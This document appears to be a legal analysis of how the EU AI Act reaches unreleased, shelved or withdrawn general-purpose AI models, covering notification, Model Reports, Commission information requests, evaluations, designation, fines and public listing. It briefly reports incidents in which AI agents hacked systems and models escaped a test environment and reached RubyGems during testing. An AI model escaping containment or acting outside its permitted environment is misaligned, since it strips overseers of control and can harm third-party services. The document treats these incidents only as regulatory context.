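The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model is a signatory. It notifies the Commission on day 4, confirms its Framework on day 32 and tests the model at its three trigger points during training. It carries out the full assessment between days 66 and 87. The assessment shows that the model can find and exploit software flaws without human help, which puts it in the Framework's highest cyber tier. Testers also easily bypass the planned filter. On day 90 the board cancels the launch and has the weights archived.

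The developer has done what Measure 4.2 requires, and the Model Report was not due for another 30 days. The developer may have a nearly complete draft but does not have to send it. Under the Code, findings from any independent evaluators who tested the model reach the AI Office with the Model Report, so they stay with the evaluators and the developer. The AI Office has a general Framework and a notice with a compute figure, and it may still expect a launch.

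The developer must keep protecting the weights and will probably have to add a cyber tier to its Framework. The Code allows simpler treatment of a model that is as safe as a "safe reference model", but the developer cannot use the shelved model as the reference for its next one. Unless a reference model was on the market before the Code came out, the company must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The developer found the shelved model's risks unacceptable, so the model would not qualify even if the developer sent the report voluntarily.

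The AI Office could not tell from the two documents whether the board cancelled the model because it was dangerous or because it performed badly, since it would hold the same documents in either case.

### A model withdrawn on day 203

In this version, the filter passes its tests and the developer launches the model through an API on day 120, with its Model Report. On day 200 the developer discovers that a method for bypassing the filter has spread online. It decides the risk is no longer acceptable and closes access three days later. It knows of no attack that used the model.

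The developer must update its Model Report because its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this, and must give the AI Office access within five business days after the update is confirmed. The update includes a log of how and why the report has changed, so the AI Office learns why the model was withdrawn. The Code has no exception for withdrawn models. The developer could still argue that there is no point in reassessing a model nobody can use, but this argument would be especially weak if its engineers still used the model.

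If the developer had withdrawn the model because it was too expensive to run, that withdrawal would not require an update, and the six-monthly updates would end once the model was no longer available. If it had withdrawn the model on day 130 after sending only an interim report on day 120, the full report would still be due by about day 141. Under the Code, the developer may delay the full report but must still send it after withdrawing the model.

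The table lists the documents in the two cases and who has them. "On request" means the company must provide the document if the AI Office asks for it.

| Document | Stopped on day 90 | Withdrawn on day 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notification | Developer and AI Office | Developer and AI Office |
| Safety and Security Framework | Developer and AI Office | Developer and AI Office |
| Results of tests during training | Developer; AI Office on request | Developer; AI Office has those relevant to the risks in the Model Report, the rest on request |
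| Full risk assessment | Developer; AI Office on request | Developer; AI Office has the results in the Model Report |
| Findings of independent evaluators, if any | Developer and evaluators | Developer, evaluators and, as far as confidentiality allows, AI Office |
| Model Report | At most a draft, held by the developer | Developer and AI Office |
| Explanation of why the model was stopped | Developer; AI Office on request | Developer and AI Office, in the updated Model Report |
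| Serious incident report | None, since there was no incident | None, since the developer knows of no incident |
| Public summary of the Model Report | None | Public, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |

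## How the Commission can learn of an unreleased model and what it can enforce

The Commission has to discover an unreleased model before it can enforce anything. In the earlier example, the developer planned to sell its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in Europe, never sent the notice, and archived the weights after cancelling the launch on day 90. No customer has used the model, and the AI Office holds no document that mentions it.

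The Commission's formal powers are in Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's online edition has the current wording of each. These powers are suited to cases where the Commission already knows which model it wants to examine. It depends mostly on other people to tell it that a model exists.

### Disclosures, tips and alerts

The developer may itself reveal the model in a research paper, a safety report or a private conversation with officials. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, shortly before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of testing incidents before the public heard of them. The Commission can learn of a model this way whatever the developer's legal status, because it can read any developer's blog posts.

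This channel is weak because the developer decides what to disclose. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required after its models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the programming language Ruby.

An employee might instead report the model to the AI Office, which runs a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can report anonymously in any EU language and upload documents through a secure inbox, according to *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). The AI Office could hardly ignore a report just because the employer denies being a provider. EU whistleblower law protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their report was true and within the law's scope, so an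 employee need not first work out who counts as a provider. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but EU law would give her little protection against an American employer.

Whistleblowers are probably the best source the Commission could have on a cancelled model. They might know both how much compute the company planned to use and whether it intended to sell the model in Europe, and companies rarely publish the latter.

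Business customers are much less likely to alert the Commission. The Commission notes in its Guidelines that companies building on a provider's model can lodge a complaint against that provider, but no customer has built on a model that was never released. If a business had early access, the developer has probably already placed the model on the market.

The scientific panel can also alert the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 independent experts who advise the office on systemic risks and on classifying models. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. For example, if a developer published a paper about a small model distilled from a much larger one that it did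 not name, the panel could estimate the larger model's size and alert the office.

Neither ground for an alert mentions a provider or the market, but the alert must include the point of contact of the model's provider. A developer could therefore argue that a model without a provider cannot be the subject of an alert. That argument seems weak, because the purpose of the requirement is to tell the AI Office whom to contact. The definition of a general-purpose model is a more serious obstacle, because it excludes at least some models used only for research.

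### Asking the developer

Once it suspects that a model exists, the Commission can request information under Article 91 from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance with the Act, including Article 52. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information for its work.

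When a model is unreleased, the Commission may need the developer's launch plans to establish that the developer is a provider, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only providers. The Commission could argue that a power to assess compliance must include the power to ask whether the rules apply. A court might accept that argument for a company that has an EU launch date or has started looking for an authorised representative. A court would find it harder to accept for a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe and has no plans to.

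Most developers of very large models already sell at least one of them in the EU, so the Commission can start by asking whether that model shares a pre-training run with any unreleased version and which other models generated its training data. The company cannot object that it is not the provider, because these questions concern a model it sells.

The Commission has a weaker legal basis for demanding a list of every model the company has trained above 10^25 FLOP. The phrase "model concerned" suggests that a request should be about a particular model, but "compliance of the provider with this Regulation" suggests that it can cover the company as a whole. The second reading is better, because under the first the Commission could check for a missed notice only if it already knew of the model. The company could still argue that it is not the provider of models it never sold.

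If a company falsely replies to an Article 91 information request that it has trained no other large model, the Commission can fine it for supplying incorrect information, whether or not it had to notify the Commission of the model it concealed.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Interviews could help establish a company's plans if nobody wrote them down.

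### Examining the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model either to assess the provider's compliance, if the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The wording of the second ground concerns only the model and does not require a breach or a sale, so it fits a dangerous model in storage fairly well.

The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, it can also hold a dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. For an archived model, that dialogue might be more useful than access, because the developer would have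 to load the weights onto servers again before anyone could test the model.

However, Article 92 requires "providers" to give the Commission access, so the disputed question of whether the developer is a provider still matters, even when the ground for the evaluation doesn't depend on it.

| Channel | Does the wording refer to a provider? | Does it require a marketed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own disclosures | No | No |
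| Whistleblower tool | Yes, in describing who can report | No |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Only in requiring a point of contact | No |
| Information request | Yes, as the recipient | Not expressly |
| Evaluation | Yes, as the party that must give access | Not expressly |

The "not expressly" entries in the last two rows help the Commission less than they seem to, because the definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) includes placing the model on the market. A company that disputes having placed its model on the market usually also disputes that it is a provider.

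### Designating a model that nobody notified

If the Commission learns of an unnotified model, it can decide to place the model in the systemic-risk tier. Article 52 provides two ways to do this, which differ in what the Commission has to show and when the developer's duties begin.

The last sentence of Article 52(1) lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified" as a model with systemic risk. The Guidelines limit this power to models that meet the high-impact condition in Article 51(1)(a) and whose provider breached its duty to notify. In practice the Commission would show that training compute passed 10^25 FLOP and that no notice arrived on time.

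The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) even if the developer has not breached the Act. To do so, it must conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The unusually efficient model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall under Article 52(4), although its developer owed no notice.

Suppose the Commission designates the archived model on day 300 and informs the developer the same day. Under Article 52(4), the duties of the systemic-risk tier begin on day 300. Under Article 52(1), they apply from when the model met the condition, which was day 18, when its compute passed the threshold. The developer would then already have had these duties for 282 days. If it did no risk assessment in that time, the designation could lead to it being accused of breaching those duties as well as failing to notify.

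The earlier date makes sense because designation after a missed notice only confirms a status the model already had. Designation also gives the developer a specific decision to challenge. The Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

A model that its developer never planned to sell is harder to designate under Article 52(1). On the intention reading, the developer breached no duty, so the condition in the Guidelines isn't met. The Commission could instead rely on the article itself, which doesn't mention a breach. But designation would achieve little, because the duties in Article 55 fall on providers, and if the model has no provider, nobody would have to perform them.

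The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with an information request, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
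- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above 500 million euros, so one with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The fines of up to 7% that The Indian Express gives for the Act as a whole do not apply to these duties.

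The maximum fine may change while the Commission investigates. In EU competition law, which uses similar wording, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision. If a court reads Article 101 the same way, an AI company whose revenue triples during an investigation would face a maximum fine three times as high.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also keep the fine proportionate and take account of commitments made under the Code. Failing to notify the Commission of a model that no one outside the company used does not look especially grave, but the infringement may have lasted a long time. A company that hid the model on purpose could expect a much higher fine than one that miscalculated its compute. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response before deciding. The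 Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Some companies that cancelled a model before 2 August 2026 may avoid a fine. The European Commission writes in the Guidelines that from that date it will enforce the duties with fines against providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". Suppose a company should have notified in January 2026, did not, and cancelled the model in April. If it still owed the notice after cancelling, it was in breach when the Commission's power to fine began. If cancelling ended the duty, the breach was over by then, and a fine would punish conduct from before the Commission had that power. It is unclear whether cancelling ends the duty, so the company would have a fairly good defence.

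### A developer that says it never became a provider

All four grounds for a fine apply only to providers, so a developer that never became one cannot be fined even for refusing to answer the Commission's questions. A company facing a large fine would almost certainly argue that it never became a provider, because that defence would rule out a fine on any ground, while disputing one missed deadline would not.

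This argument should succeed for a developer that trained its model purely for research and sells nothing in the EU, because it fails only under the training reading. A fine also needs a clear legal basis, so a court would be less willing to stretch a definition here than when interpreting the notification duty in general.

The defence that a model was never placed on the market is weak for a company that used it through an in-house system in the EU, because the European Commission treats such a model as placed on the market. The company would have to challenge the reasoning in recital 97 and could not rely on having no customers.

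The hardest case is the developer that planned a European launch and cancelled it on day 90. Its defence depends on the release reading. Under the intention reading, which is the most likely of the three to prevail, the fine can stand.

The developer might then argue that it was not negligent because its reading of an unclear law was reasonable. In competition cases, EU courts have generally not let companies avoid fines on the ground that they misjudged the law. The argument is even weaker here because the Commission published its own view in the Guidelines in July 2025, so a developer that disagreed at least knew the risk. A court could still reduce the fine because the point was unsettled. It would more likely than not uphold a moderate fine for deliberately withholding the notice, but probably not a fine near the ceiling for an honest disagreement about the law.

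A company that sells other models in the EU can still argue that it was never the provider of the model it never released, but it has less to gain from this defence. It is the provider of the models it sells, so the Commission can fine it for obstructing an inquiry into them.

### Restricting a model that is not on sale

Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate risks after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

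The first power does not cover Article 52, so the Commission cannot use it to demand a late notice. The third is of little use when a model has no users, although the Commission might use a restriction to stop a planned first release. Mitigation is the most useful power for an archived model. The Commission could, for example, ask for better protection of the weights, but only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious risk.

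Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier nevertheless presented restriction and recall as available "in extreme cases" when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU. A recall order depends on that information.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such safeguards would address the company's practices rather than a single model, which makes more sense when that model may already be in storage.

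The Commission told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks lasts from the start of a model's large pre-training run "until its retirement". It did not define retirement. If archiving a model counts as retirement, the Commission could no longer ask for new safeguards, though it could still punish an earlier breach.

### What the public can find out

The Commission may know about an unreleased model long before the public does, or without the public ever learning of it. Under Article 52(6), it must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date. That paragraph sets no deadline for the first list, no interval for updates, and no requirements for what the list should contain besides the models.

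The duty to list a model applies whether or not the model is on the market. In the running example, a notice sent on day 4 would not justify an entry, because the model joins the tier only when its compute passes the threshold on day 18. From then on it belongs on the list, even if the developer cancels the launch.

But the Commission must also protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. A developer would probably argue that the existence of an unannounced model is a business secret, since competitors could learn from it what the company is building and when. That argument is good while the company still plans to launch the model, but it weakens once the company has announced the cancellation, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

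A model's absence from such a list would therefore prove very little. The developer might have failed to notify the Commission, or the Commission might have accepted a rebuttal or agreed to keep the model confidential.

Article 78 protects the documents behind any entry. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 78*, the Commission must protect trade secrets, including source code, and the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security interests and says the rules are meant to ensure trustful cooperation between authorities. A company will be more willing to report a planned model early if it knows that its compute estimate won't be made public.

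The protection of trade secrets does not apply in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when someone reveals misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This exception might help an employee or journalist who discloses a hidden model, but it does not require the Commission to publish anything.

Anyone living in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the general law on public access. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for a particular company's notification would probably fail because of the company's commercial interests. A request for a document that records how many notifications the AI Office has received would have a better chance,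 because a total would not reveal any company's plans. But the law covers only existing documents, so the Commission would not have to compile the total.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq may have used the date of the announcement, since 29 August was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler's date is more likely for the requests themselves because his firm represents model providers in the EU.

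One set of requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq does not list notification under Article 52 among the subjects. Answers to the security questions could still reveal something about unreleased models if a company stores their weights on the same servers as its products' weights.

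The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", but a model provider should treat them as binding. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, though they can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which governs requests about models, makes no exception for simple requests. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

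In October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving a request does not mean that a company broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's reporting, says the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about the summer's hacking incidents insufficient. Those incidents happened during testing, so when the Commission assesses the companies' replies, it may have to decide whether its powers depend on a model having reached the market.

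These steps are preliminary, and none is a fine, a designation or a finding that a company failed to notify a model. The RubyGems incident comes closest, since the Commission has said that OpenAI did not send a serious incident report that Article 55 required. That duty is separate from model notification, and Soares mentions no penalty for the missing report.

The AI Office has limited capacity to look for unreported models. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and AP reported in July that it was adding 38 to monitor AI companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the staffing inadequate. The AI Office also has more than 30 companies' replies to check, which gives it good reason to examine models on sale first. An archived model may stay unknown unless someone who worked on it reports it.
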